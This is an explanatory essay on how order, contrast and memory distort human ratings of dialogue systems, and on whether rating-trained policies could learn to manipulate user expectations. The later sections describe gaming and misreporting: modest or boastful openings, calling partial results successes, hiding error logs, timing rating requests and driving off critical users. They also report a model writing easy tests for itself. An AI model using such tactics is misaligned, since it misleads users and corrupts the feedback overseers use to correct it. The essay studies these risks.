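Suppose a caller uses an email system that mishears half her requests, and then one that mishears a quarter of them. If she judges the second system against the first, she rates it higher than if she had tried it alone, which is called contrast. But she may still be annoyed from the first call, or start from the low rating she has just given and adjust upwards too little. Her second rating then ends up too close to her first, which is called assimilation.

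Practice and fatigue can change the call itself. A caller who learns to speak in short commands while using the first system may have a better call with the second. A higher rating for the second system would then reflect a real improvement in the call, but one caused by her practice rather than by the system. Fatigue can make later calls worse. By the fifth call about an imaginary restaurant, callers may speak carelessly or lose patience, whichever system they are using.

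Practice and fatigue depend mostly on how many calls the user has already made, while contrast and assimilation depend on what the previous system was like. Counterbalancing controls for practice and fatigue much better than for contrast and assimilation.

### What counterbalancing corrects

Suppose system A merits a 4 and system B a 3, and that contrast moves the score of the system tried second away from the first system's score by *k* = 0.3 times the difference between them.

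| Order | Score for A | Score for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 4.0 | 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.7 | 1.3 |
| B first | 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Average of both orders | 4.15 | 2.85 | 1.3 |

Counterbalancing gives the right ranking but a difference of 1.3 instead of 1. Averaging cannot remove the exaggeration, because the difference is exaggerated equally in both orders. In general, a true difference *d* becomes (1 + *k*)*d*. Assimilation makes *k* negative, and a *k* of −0.3 would shrink the difference to 0.7. The size of the difference matters if a developer has to decide whether the better system justifies a higher running cost. To check for carry-over, an evaluator can compare only the scores that each system received when it came first (4 and 3 here). That uses half the data and turns the study into a between-subjects comparison.

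Practice can reverse a ranking if users always try the old system first. Suppose that without practice the old system would score 3 and the new one 2.8, and that practice adds 0.4 to whichever comes second. The old system then gets 3 and the new one 3.2, so the developer replaces the old system with a worse one. With counterbalancing, each system comes second for half the users and gains 0.2 on average. The averages are then 3.2 for the old system and 3.0 for the new one, which preserves the true difference of 0.2.

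Counterbalancing the order works only if practice raises both systems' scores equally. Suppose people learn to use short commands with the old system, which adds 0.6 to the new system's score when it comes second. The new system accepts free speech, so using it first doesn't help people with the old one. With half the users starting on each system, the new system's average rises from 2.8 to 3.1, which wrongly ranks it above the old system's 3.0.

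With more than two systems, putting each one equally often in each position is not enough to control contrast. Suppose four chatbots, W, X, Y and Z, merit scores of 2, 3.4, 4.5 and 3.6. An evaluator uses the orders WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX and ZWXY, so each chatbot appears once in every position. But in three of the four orders, X comes right after W, which is worse, and Z comes right after Y, which is better. If contrast shifts each chatbot's score by 0.3 times the difference between its merit and the previous chatbot's (*k* = 0.3), X averages 3.72 and Z only 3.40, although Z is better.

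The orders WXZY, XYWZ, YZXW and ZWYX avoid this problem because each chatbot also follows every other chatbot exactly once. X then averages 3.41 and Z 3.67. The ranking is right again, but the measured difference is 0.26 instead of the true 0.2, the same 30% exaggeration as with two systems.

### Few direct tests, and mixed results

Researchers often evaluate dialogue systems in ways that allow carry-over. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), crowd workers had six conversations, each with a different chatbot, so carry-over could affect all but the first. For quality control, the researchers also had workers talk to a chatbot whose replies they had deliberately degraded. If contrast works as in the example, the chatbot that came next had an advantage.

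Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that the first model a person rates can influence their later scores, though they cite psychological research for this and don't test it themselves. They add that raters can shift over time, so researchers often have to collect new ratings of old models alongside those of a new one. One method they compare shows two models' replies side by side, in random order, after each of the rater's messages. The rater picks the better reply, so neither model is rated after the other. But the chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, so each model may have to continue from a reply the other wrote.

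Few studies have directly tested whether order affects ratings of dialogue systems. Nakamura, Marques and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Different Factors on the UX Evaluation*, studied a shopping app built around a chatbot and found that the order of interactions had no significant effect on how people evaluated it. They tested only one app, so the result does not rule out that using one system changes how people rate a rival they try next. In the search-system experiment described earlier, people rated the target system higher after using a difficult system than after an easy one, but those systems were not conversational.

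A study of drag-and-drop tasks shows more clearly how order can change a comparison. In *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference* (Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin, 2017), 73 students dragged squares onto targets with a mouse. In one series the square snapped helpfully into place, and in another the students had to position it themselves. The helpful version was preferred by 81% of students overall, by 90% of those who tried it second and by 68% of those who tried it first (p = .03). An evaluator who always presented the helpful version second would therefore have overstated its popularity. Order made no difference when one version got in the way, because about 95% rejected that version anyway.

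The earlier system sometimes has the advantage. Cockburn and colleagues cite one study in which people generally preferred the first computer-generated voice they heard, and another in which people preferred the first of two progress bars. In both cases, always testing the new version second would have put it at a disadvantage.

Much more data exist on people who rate long series of short texts. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined whether a crowd worker's answer depended on the previous one after allowing for what the text deserved:

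answer = β₀ + β₁ × previous answer + β₂ × correct answer + noise

The correct answers came from experts or, for translations, from the average of at least 15 workers. A β₁ of zero means there is no carry-over, a positive value indicates assimilation, and a negative value indicates contrast or the gambler's fallacy, which here is the belief that a no is due after several yeses.

The sign of β₁ depended on the task. It was −0.19 when workers judged, yes or no, whether one sentence followed from another, and −0.51 when they judged which of two events came first. Both figures exclude workers who gave the same answer every time. Giving one answer therefore lowered the odds of giving it again by about 17% and 40%, respectively. When workers rated translations on a slider from 0 to 100, β₁ was positive but small, at 0.03 for the most reliable workers. It fell from 0.044 in the first third of the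 task to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because workers had settled on how to use the scale.

Translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one. Mathur and colleagues think this is enough to change a ranking of systems. However, a β₁ of 0.03 would produce a gap of only about 0.07, so more than half of the 0.18 may have other causes, such as good translations following good ones by chance. Averaging 15 workers' scores only reduced the gap to 0.12, because all 15 saw the translations in the same order.

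Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the errors mostly cancel out in the average. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a project that did this, but one of its annotators still noticed that they tended to give a text a lower subjectivity score after several highly subjective texts in a row. Even with random orders, individual ratings contain these errors, which matters if a system learns from those ratings.

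These experiments show that carry-over can go in either direction, but they don't measure how large it is for dialogue systems. A user who has just spent ten minutes trying to book a flight has a much stronger impression to carry over than a worker who moves quickly from one translation to the next and doesn't need anything from either.

### Do late or extreme moments dominate the final score?

Order may also matter within a single dialogue, because a user who gives one score at the end has to sum up many moments from memory. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Cockburn and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which participants held a hand in 14°C water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. Most chose to repeat the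 longer trial, although it involved more total discomfort.

Cockburn and colleagues tested this with computers by giving students two series of 16 drag-and-drop tasks. The series differed only in when four especially easy or four especially annoying tasks came. The students then chose which series they would rather repeat.

| Series compared | Preferred the first-named series |
|---|---|
| Easy tasks at the end or at the start | 68% |
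| Easy tasks at the end or in the middle | 81% |
| Easy tasks at the start or in the middle | 51% |
| Annoying tasks at the start or at the end | 74% |
| Annoying tasks in the middle or at the end | 60% |
| Annoying tasks in the middle or at the start | 37% |

Only the first, second and fourth results were significant, and all three involve the end of the series. An earlier experiment with 46 students found similar but weaker preferences that were not significant. Cockburn and colleagues also review two earlier studies of the peak-end rule, in which the predicted preference appeared in only one of three comparisons of on-screen forms and one of eight comparisons of computer games.

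The 68% in the first row is an average across two counterbalanced orders, and order had a large effect. Among students who did the series with the easy ending second, 94% chose it, compared with 42% of those who did it first. The effect of an ending may therefore fade quickly, in which case the last reply would affect a survey sent the next day less than a rating given as the chat closes.

The evaluator's choice of question may matter too. Cockburn and colleagues cite research in which people watched a display of a job applicant's right and wrong answers. Later answers had more influence on how satisfied people were with the applicant, while earlier answers had more influence on how many they thought were correct. If the same is true of dialogues, answers to "How satisfied were you?" would depend more on the end of a call than answers to "How often did the system understand you?" would.

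The best dialogue data come from *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems*, by Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues. The paper apparently describes the restaurant-search experiment that Wolters and colleagues later reanalysed. All 25 users went through the same five scripted dialogues, with the same planned errors, in different orders. After each turn, they rated the dialogue so far, giving 1,027 valid ratings.

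Each rating correlated at about 0.54 with the rating one turn earlier and 0.28 with the rating two turns earlier. Engelbrecht and colleagues take this as a sign that users were rating the whole dialogue so far, as the researchers had asked. But the dialogues averaged about eight turns, so if users had given every turn equal weight, their ratings would hardly have changed late in a dialogue and the correlations should have been much higher. The correlations fit better with an impression that loses about half its weight with each new turn. An error three turns before the end would then count only an eighth as much as the same error in the last turn. This is a rough estimate, because the fixed positions of the errors in the scripts also affect the correlations.

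Users also raised their ratings again once a problem had passed. Some raised them when the error occurred, and explained afterwards that they liked how the system had offered help and rephrased the question. So how a system recovers from an error may matter as much as when the error happens.

Engelbrecht and colleagues collected a final score after each dialogue but do not report whether the last or the worst turns affected it most. Liu, Karimnazarov and White's *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) comes closer to answering this. In that study, 450 crowd workers each discussed a decision, such as whether to use AI in hiring, with ChatGPT and had to send at least four prompts. After each reply, they marked whether it had exceeded, met or fallen short of their expectations. Satisfaction with the whole session correlated weakly with the marks for both the first reply (0.159) and the last (0.147),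 with no sign that the last reply counted for more.

### Experience from outside the laboratory

Counterbalancing cannot control for which systems people had used before the study. In the ChatGPT experiment, people who already used ChatGPT frequently were more likely to say that its replies met or exceeded their expectations. On a scale where 3 apparently meant that a reply exceeded expectations, the median of their average marks was 2.6, compared with 2.4 for people who had never or only occasionally used it.

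Liu and colleagues suggest that familiarity brings expectations into line with what the system can do. But they did not assign people to use ChatGPT frequently, so the link between frequent use and higher ratings is only a correlation. People who like ChatGPT's replies probably use it more. Frequent users may also know how to get better replies, and their prompts were shorter and varied more from one to the next. Some people may be generous raters who enjoy new technology. Frequent users of voice assistants such as Alexa also gave ChatGPT higher ratings than infrequent users did, though that experience can't have taught them much about what ChatGPT does well.

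Lower expectations do not explain why frequent users gave higher marks. Liu and colleagues asked about 18 purposes, and for two of them, exploring social and ethical questions and finding things without fixed criteria, frequent users expected slightly more of ChatGPT than other people did. A strong contrast effect should have made them harder to please.

Nakamura and colleagues found the reverse with the chatbot-based shopping app, where people who had used similar apps tended to give lower ratings. Experience with a system may teach people to use it well, while experience with similar ones gives them something to compare it with. That would explain both results, but so would differences between the participants.

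### When returning users judge a new version by the old one

A system that learns from ratings while people use it keeps changing, and many of its users come back. If they compare each version with the last, their rating of the same behaviour depends on which version came before. This could happen with an assistant that the same people use every week, if contrast works as in the example with A and B.

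| Week | Quality of the version | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4.26 |

The assistant doesn't change between weeks 2 and 3, but its rating falls by 0.3 because users no longer compare it with the poor version from week 1. The week 4 version is the best so far, yet users rate it lower than the week 2 version. An algorithm that kept the policy with the highest rating in any single week would go back to the week 2 version. With assimilation, the week 2 version would instead get 3.7 at first and 4.0 a week later, so a developer who tested it only briefly would underestimate the improvement.

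The problem is smaller if the developer tests both versions at the same time, assigning users to them at random. In week 4, users who kept the previous version would rate it 4.0, and users who got the new one would rate it 4.26. Both groups compare their version with the same week 3 version, so the ranking is right, but the difference is again 30% too large.

Over the whole month, most of the error cancels out. If *q*ₜ is the quality in week *t* and each user gives one rating a week, the ratings after week 1 add up to

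Σ rₜ = Σ qₜ + k(q_last − q_first)

because what one version gains by being better than its predecessor, the next loses by having a better predecessor. In this simple model, an algorithm that maximised the total over a long period would gain almost nothing by making the assistant worse and then better again. But an algorithm that credits each rating only to the policy in use at the time would not notice the cost to the next version.

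Real users' standards probably change more slowly than this and depend on more than one previous version. If quality stays at 4 and a user's standard moves halfway towards it each week, the rating after the improvement in week 2 falls from 4.3 to 4.15 and then to about 4.08. A developer could mistake this decline for a fault in the software. Users may also try other companies' assistants, and a better one could lower the reward for unchanged replies.

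The drag-and-drop and translation experiments don't show how large *k* would be for people who return after a week, or whether it would be positive. To measure it, a developer could give the same version to two random groups of returning users, one that had previously used a better version and one that had used a worse version. If the group that had used the worse version gives higher ratings, *k* is positive.

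## Could a policy rewarded by ratings learn to manage expectations?

In the month-long example, an assistant's ratings changed because users remembered earlier versions. An assistant can also change users' standards within a single conversation, and a policy trained on their ratings may learn to do so.

A dialogue system speaks before the user rates it, and some of its remarks change how much the user expects. The rating doesn't show whether the service or the user's expectations changed, so learning from ratings reinforces remarks that raise the rating only by changing expectations, as well as remarks that improve the service.

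The least certain step is that a system's own remarks can change expectations enough to matter, because in most of the experiments described so far a researcher or a web page described the system. But in one customer-service experiment, explicitly lowering expectations before the chat made angry customers respond less negatively. Khadpe and colleagues also cite interviews in which users of assistants such as Alexa came across joke commands during ordinary use. The assistant's replies raised their expectations, and they were disappointed when they found its limits.

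There is better evidence that scores alone do not reveal a change in raters' standards. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), people judged language models more harshly over time although the models had not changed. Individual voters became stricter, and those who joined later were stricter from their first recorded vote. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models were getting worse. Comparing systems at the same time corrects for this drift, but not for a system that lowers users' standards only in its own conversations.

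A system could learn to manage expectations without intending to. If ELVIS, the email system, had been able to open a call with either "What would you like to do?" or "I often mishear people. What would you like to do?", Walker's algorithm would have picked whichever opening led to higher scores. Her table of situations and moves had no entry for what the caller expected, so if the warning raised scores by lowering expectations, the algorithm would have picked it without representing that cause.

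### When learning would find such a remark

Whether a policy would learn to manage expectations depends on how developers train it. The rating has to come after the remark that sets expectations, and from someone the remark influenced. A user who scores the whole call has heard the opening, unlike an outside reader who sees only the last exchange.

Many developers of language models train a *preference model* to predict which replies people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward instead of using people's ratings directly. This may make the incentive weaker than users' own ratings would suggest. For example, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that selecting replies with a standard preference model did not substantially change the rate of replies that could disempower users, although raw user feedback seemed to favour them.

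The policy also has to try different remarks during training. ELVIS could not have learned to warn users, however many calls it handled, because a warning was not among its available actions. A language model composes its own replies, so its opening remarks vary without anyone planning it.

The credit for a good rating must also reach the early turn. Walker's algorithm carried it back from the end of the call. *UserRL* (2025), which trains language models in conversations with simulated users, compares several newer methods. One assigns the same reward to every turn, so an opening would get as much credit as the final answer. Another gives each turn the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less. If each turn's delay reduced the credit by a tenth, the opening of an eight-turn dialogue would get 48% of the credit for a rating at the end. Simulated users, though, give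 a policy an incentive to manage expectations only if their scores depend on what they expected.

Finally, the effect has to be large enough for learning to find it among all the other reasons why ratings vary.

### Modest and boastful openings

The linear model introduced earlier can illustrate how large this effect could be. Suppose users have the weights *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5, so that each extra point of expectation lowers their rating by 0.35. If they expect 4 and get a service worth 3.5, they rate it 3.325. If a modest opening lowers their expectation to 3, they rate the same service 3.675, a gain of 0.35.

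However, the opening takes up a turn. If this lowers quality by 0.1 points, the rating falls by 0.135, because users receive less and also compare what they receive with what they expected. That leaves a gain of 0.215. The table also shows a boastful opening that raises the expectation to 5 with the same loss of quality. It also covers users with the other pair of weights used earlier.

| Opening | Expectation | Quality | Rating if a = 0.1, b = 0.5 | Rating if a = 0.4, b = 0.2 |
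|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 3.5 | 3.325 | 3.640 |
| Modest | 3 | 3.4 | 3.540 | 3.288 |
| Boastful | 5 | 3.4 | 2.840 | 3.848 |

Training on ratings would favour the modest opening with users of the first type and the boastful one with users of the second, although both make the service worse than the plain opening does. With users of the first type, the modest opening would still raise ratings if it lowered quality by as much as a quarter of a point, since the break-even loss is 0.35/1.35, or about 0.26.

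How many dialogues would it take to detect a gain of 0.215? A common rule of thumb for the number needed with each opening is

n = 16 × SD² / difference²

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. This number gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the standard deviation is 1.2 points, *n* is 16 × 1.44 / 0.0462, or about 500.

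A learning algorithm may settle on an opening by luck before the difference is statistically significant. After 50 dialogues with each opening, the modest one would still have the lower average nearly one time in five. After 500, this would happen about two times in a thousand. Walker's experiment, with 219 training dialogues, would probably be too small to detect the difference, but a company that collects thousands of ratings a day could detect it quickly.

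The number of dialogues needed also depends on the rating form and on how often each opening occurs. Averages of several questions vary less than single scores. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, for example, pre-session ratings of usefulness and ease of use had standard deviations of 0.54 to 0.73 on a five-point scale. With a standard deviation of 0.65, about 150 dialogues per opening would be enough. If users gave a thumbs up or down instead, and the modest opening raised the share of thumbs up from 70% to 74%, detecting the difference would take about 2,000 dialogues per opening. If only one dialogue in fifty used the modest opening, even the original example would need about 13,000 dialogues in total.

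Khadpe and colleagues' results suggest that a policy rewarded by ratings would learn to be modest, while Morabito and colleagues' results suggest, more weakly, that it would learn to boast. So we cannot predict from the argument which of these a particular system would learn.

If half the users are of each type, the plain opening has the best average (3.48, against 3.41 for the modest opening and 3.34 for the boastful one), so a policy that treats everyone alike would not raise its average rating by being modest or boastful. But a policy that could tell the types apart, perhaps from how users write, could average 3.69 by being modest with one type and boastful with the other. Personalisation could therefore create an incentive to manage expectations that doesn't show up in the overall averages.

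### Other ways to a higher score

A system can lower users' expectations without describing its abilities. Suppose a travel assistant usually finds about five suitable flights. It could say "I'll see whether I can find one" and then show three. The user would then compare the three flights with the one they were led to expect, rather than with the usual five.

The policy can also present a partial result as a success. A user who asks the system to book a restaurant table might read "Good news, I found a place with free tables on Friday!" and have to make the booking herself. The reply makes finding a restaurant seem to be the task.

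*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a related problem, in which people judge an AI system's work but see only part of it. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If users take a log without errors as a good sign, hiding the errors earns a better rating. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy makes people overestimate its results, and *overjustification* when it gives up real performance to make a good impression. They prove that when the same events always look the same to the user, a policy that maximises apparent performance but is worse than the best possible policy must do at least one of these.

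Hiding an error misleads the user about the result she got, while managing expectations changes what she compares that result with. Calling a partial result a success can do both. The modest opening in the example partly resembles overjustification, because it lowers quality by 0.1 points to make a better impression.

If the policy controls when to ask for a score, it can also choose moments when the score is likely to be high. Suppose 60% of a system's dialogues succeed and get an average score of 4, while the other 40% fail and get an average of 2. The average over all dialogues is 3.2. If the system asks for a score after 80% of its successes but only 20% of its failures, the scores it collects average 3.7.

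Driving away dissatisfied users has a similar effect. In the restaurant-search experiment, critical users gave an average rating of 2.8 and positive users 3.5, so a system with equal numbers of each would average 3.15. If half the critical users left before rating, perhaps because a chatty introduction annoyed them, the average would rise to 3.27. This works only if developers leave unrated dialogues out of the training data instead of counting them as failures.

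Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this possibility in a simulated news service. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in the data an algorithm receives that is caused by its own behaviour. The service's algorithm was scored on how accurately it predicted which articles people would click on, so it could do better either by predicting well or by ending up with users who were easy to predict. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations affected who stayed, so the result does not show how often this happens in real services.

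Choosing when users give ratings and driving users away change which judgements are counted, but not anyone's standard, so they are not expectation management in the strict sense. An average rating doesn't show either kind of change.

### Models of users whose standards can change

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward function, so the same conversation always deserves the same reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model describes both the situation *s* and the user's state of mind θ, which includes anything that affects the user's evaluation, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action *a* can change both:

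T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the action leads to the new situation *s′* and the new state of mind θ′. The reward R_θ depends on the state of mind, so the same reply can be worth more to one user than to another, or worth more to the same user after a warning. In the example with the two openings, θ includes the expectation *e*.

A designer has to decide whether to judge the conversation by the user's expectation at the start or at the end. The modest opening raises the rating from 3.325 to 3.54 if the standard is her final expectation of 3, but lowers it by 0.135, to 3.19, if the standard is her initial expectation of 4. The incentive to lower expectations therefore exists only if the final expectation is the standard, as it is when users rate a call after it ends.

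Carroll and colleagues liken *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the usual way of training language models on human judgements, to maximising this final reward. In RLHF, people judge replies after reading them. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model could earn these people's approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Always using the initial standard causes other problems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user starts out approving of his unhealthy ways of thinking. If the chatbot maximises approval by his initial standard, it will keep encouraging them even if he would later have questioned them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal policy.

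By their definition, a policy influences users if their states of mind develop differently than they would have with a system that does nothing. There is an incentive to influence if every optimal policy influences users in this sense. The influence need not be deliberate or harmful. For a dialogue system, it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean, since a silent assistant also changes what a caller expects.

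One of their theorems concerns users with two possible states of mind, who can't return to the first once they have moved to the second. If the best achievable average reward is clearly higher after the change than without it, every policy that maximises total reward over a long enough period will cause the change. This holds even if the change temporarily lowers rewards, because later gains eventually outweigh the loss.

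The theorem may not apply to expectations because they can recover. In the example, suppose the same person returns each week, the quality stays at 3.5, and her expectation moves halfway towards it each time. Ignoring the penalty for the extra turn, a single warning then gains 0.35 in the first week, 0.175 in the second and 0.0875 in the third. To keep the full gain, the system would have to keep lowering her expectations. But recovery may be slow. Khadpe and colleagues cite research in which initial expectations still affected evaluations after weeks of use.

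The incentive is easier to see in the diagrams used by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. An opening can affect the rating by two paths:

- opening → service → rating
- opening → expectation → rating

A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its action through that thing to its reward. The lower path therefore makes an incentive to control expectations possible. Removing that path from the objective removes the incentive, but the system may still change expectations as a side effect. These researchers define a system as influencing something intentionally if it has an incentive to control it and does influence it. By that definition, even ELVIS's table of moves could have lowered expectations intentionally, although it had no concept of a caller.

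Their main concern is things like political views, for which it may be impossible or wrong to specify the right value. The right value is easier to specify for expectations, because an expectation about a system's performance can be accurate or inaccurate.

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models users whose hidden states, such as happiness, frustration or confidence in the reply, change during a conversation and affect their satisfaction. The learner sees only feedback that depends on that satisfaction, such as a yes or no. By modelling these states, the paper's methods can learn from fewer conversations than methods that treat the whole history as one situation. But the best policy is still the one with the highest expected satisfaction, so the objective does not distinguish between giving a better answer and making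 the user easier to satisfy. If hidden expectations affected the feedback, a more efficient learner might also learn to manage them sooner.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a policy may shift a user's preferences compared with a baseline policy. A similar limit on shifting expectations would allow some influence, but it would have to treat accurate and inaccurate corrections differently. Otherwise, it might stop a system from telling an overconfident user the truth.

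### Why rating single replies does not remove the incentive

Some training rewards a language model for one reply at a time. The rating a user gives three turns later then doesn't affect the reward for a modest opening, which removes part of the incentive to manage expectations.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a language model wrote tests for a program that a user had described, then wrote the program. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered everything the user wanted. Its reward for the program depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also reinforced the way the model had written the tests, so the model learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass, and its programs did badly on separate, better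 tests. When the researchers reinforced each step only with its own reward, the model received less reward but wrote better programs.

Writing an easy test for oneself is much like telling a user to expect little. But the researchers designed the task so that the model could write its own test, and initially told it to program badly so that training had something to improve. The result shows that a model can learn such a strategy, not that models usually do. Farquhar and colleagues also prove more generally that a system that maximises only the reward for its current step has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them.

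A single reply can still contain both a disclaimer and an answer. If a reply begins "This is a very hard question, and most sources get it wrong, but here is what I found", the disclaimer can lower the user's standard before they reach the answer, and the rating rewards the disclaimer along with the answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not prevent a model from gaining reward within one step, for example by telling users what they want to hear. A model that learns to begin replies with disclaimers may also do so at the start of long conversations, where they lower the standard for everything that follows.

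Considering only the next reward can even make some influence more attractive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that maximises only the next click will choose it, while one that considers a longer period may learn to avoid it. Similarly, a system that learns from single replies would not account for users gradually getting tired of its disclaimers.

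Short-sighted learning is also hard to guarantee. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a whole point. Learners trained to maximize only the current reward almost always defected, as the researchers intended. But when the researchers trained many of them in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the learners often cooperated, giving up reward now for reward later. Another common algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without this selection. Because it mostly repeated its choices, it usually cooperated right after having cooperated, when rewards were high, and this made cooperation look better than it was.

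Both could happen with dialogue systems. A developer might train several versions on single replies and then release the one with the best ratings over a month. This favours a version whose early remarks raise later ratings, even though the training gave no credit for that. And if a version is modest throughout a conversation, users rate its later modest replies by standards it has already lowered. An algorithm might then credit those replies with the effect of earlier ones.

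### Objections

Users might learn to ignore disclaimers. If everyone ignored them completely, the modest opening would only waste a turn, and the policy would learn to drop it. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true performance coincide if the person judging knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic. If users only partly discount the disclaimer, the policy may still learn to use it. In the worked example, the opening raises ratings as long as it lowers the expectation by more than 0.39 points, because 0.39 × 0.35 just offsets the 0.135 points lost to the extra turn. A user could therefore ignore 60% of the effect and the opening would still raise ratings, but so slightly that the policy would need far more training dialogues to learn it.

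Experience with chatbots may not make people much better at discounting misleading descriptions. In Morabito and colleagues' study, neither how often people used chatbots nor how comfortable they were with AI significantly changed the effect of the description. However, the 162 participants were too few to rule out a moderate difference, and they had no chance to learn that the description was misleading. If people learned to ignore all disclaimers, they would also ignore the honest ones.

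Khadpe and colleagues' third study suggests that a modest system loses users, which could also discourage a policy from lowering expectations. But a policy that controls only the conversation speaks to people who have already decided to try the system, perhaps because of confident advertising. Some may still leave when they hear the warning. If the reward is the average rating among those who stay, their departure doesn't lower it. If the developer instead counts each departure as a rating of 1, the modest opening in the example still raises the average reward as long as no more than about 8% of users leave because of it. Counting departures therefore weakens the incentive to lower expectations, and removes it if enough people leave.

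Accurate expectations are good for users, so a system that learns to correct an exaggerated idea of its abilities may help them. But under the linear model, as with the accurate and understated warnings discussed earlier, lowering expectations below the truth earns as much reward as lowering them by the same amount towards it, so nothing makes learning stop once expectations are accurate. And if users assimilate, learning would discourage even the accurate remark.

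The outcome is better if disappointments affect ratings more than pleasant surprises do, because learning would favour accurate descriptions, provided they don't take an extra turn. But in the earlier illustration, their advantage over a half-point error was only about 0.05 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, detecting that difference would take roughly 9,000 dialogues with each description.

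## Has a trained system been seen to do this?

No published experiment seems to have directly shown a trained system raising its ratings by changing what users expect. Such an experiment would have to show that the system had learned from users' ratings to say things that changed their expectations, and that its ratings rose in a way better service could not explain. In related studies, researchers have trained systems on real users' scores, designers have written remarks that may lower expectations, and language models have learned to raise their scores without serving users better. None of these studies measured whether training had changed users' expectations.

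### Telephone systems that learned from callers

In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) trained a telephone guide to restaurants and pubs in Cambridge on its callers' judgements. Paid callers had tasks such as finding a pub that allows children and has a TV, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of the call, they pressed 1 if they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had completed the task, and 0 otherwise. The reward was 20 points for a 1 and nothing for a 0, with one point deducted per turn in either case. The policy began by acting at random and changed after every call. Over 24 days, 252 people made 2,960 calls.

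The policy chose among eleven basic moves. In the published dialogues, the system recommends a venue, gives details about it, checks what the caller wants and asks whether the caller needs anything else. It never comments on its own abilities, so the policy could learn few ways to change callers' expectations.

The researchers compared these calls with calls to two other policies, one that acted at random and one that had learned from a program that imitated callers.

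| | Random | Learning from callers | Trained on simulated callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls rated successful | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Tasks fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Completed tasks rated successful | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Uncompleted tasks rated successful | 26% | 57% | 68% |

The policy with the highest figure in the last row, 68%, had never received a rating from a real caller, so it cannot have learned from callers' ratings to make failures look like successes. Gašić and colleagues think that callers find success and failure harder to tell apart once a system behaves sensibly, and that they then tend to report success. The failures may also have been less serious. With a random policy, an uncompleted task could mean the wrong pub, while with a trained one it could mean that the caller forgot to ask for the postcode.

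After about 1,500 calls, the callers' ratings diverged from the objective completion rates. The policy could have learned to win undeserved ratings, but callers' mistakes could also explain the divergence, since Gašić and colleagues point out that callers sometimes forgot or confused what the task required. They do not report which of the system's moves became more common. One to check would be "Can I help you with anything else?", because a caller who hears it straight after the name of a pub may think the task is finished.

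Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used a similar restaurant guide with 20 moves and the same kind of reward. Fixed templates turned each move into words, so the policy could not change the phrasing. In one version, success depended on how callers answered "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The researchers chose this question so that the fluency of the replies would not affect the score. It probably also reduces the effect of expectations, because whether a caller got the address doesn't depend on how much they expected.

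Callers of this version reported success in 90.7% of calls between the 400th and the 500th training call, and in 87.1% between the 500th and the 850th, so the policy had not learned to raise its ratings steadily. This is weak evidence about less restricted systems. Even if one of the 20 moves had been a modest opening, distinguishing a 91% success rate from an 87% one would have taken about 1,000 calls with each opening, by the rule of thumb from the previous section.

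### Modesty that designers wrote

Bowden, Juraska and colleagues (2019), in *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling*, describe SlugBot, an entry in the 2018 Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for programs that can chat about any subject. When SlugBot misunderstood someone, it often apologised and said that it was not good at certain things. In August 2018 it had more than 10,000 conversations with owners of Alexa devices, who rated it 3.09 out of 5 on average.

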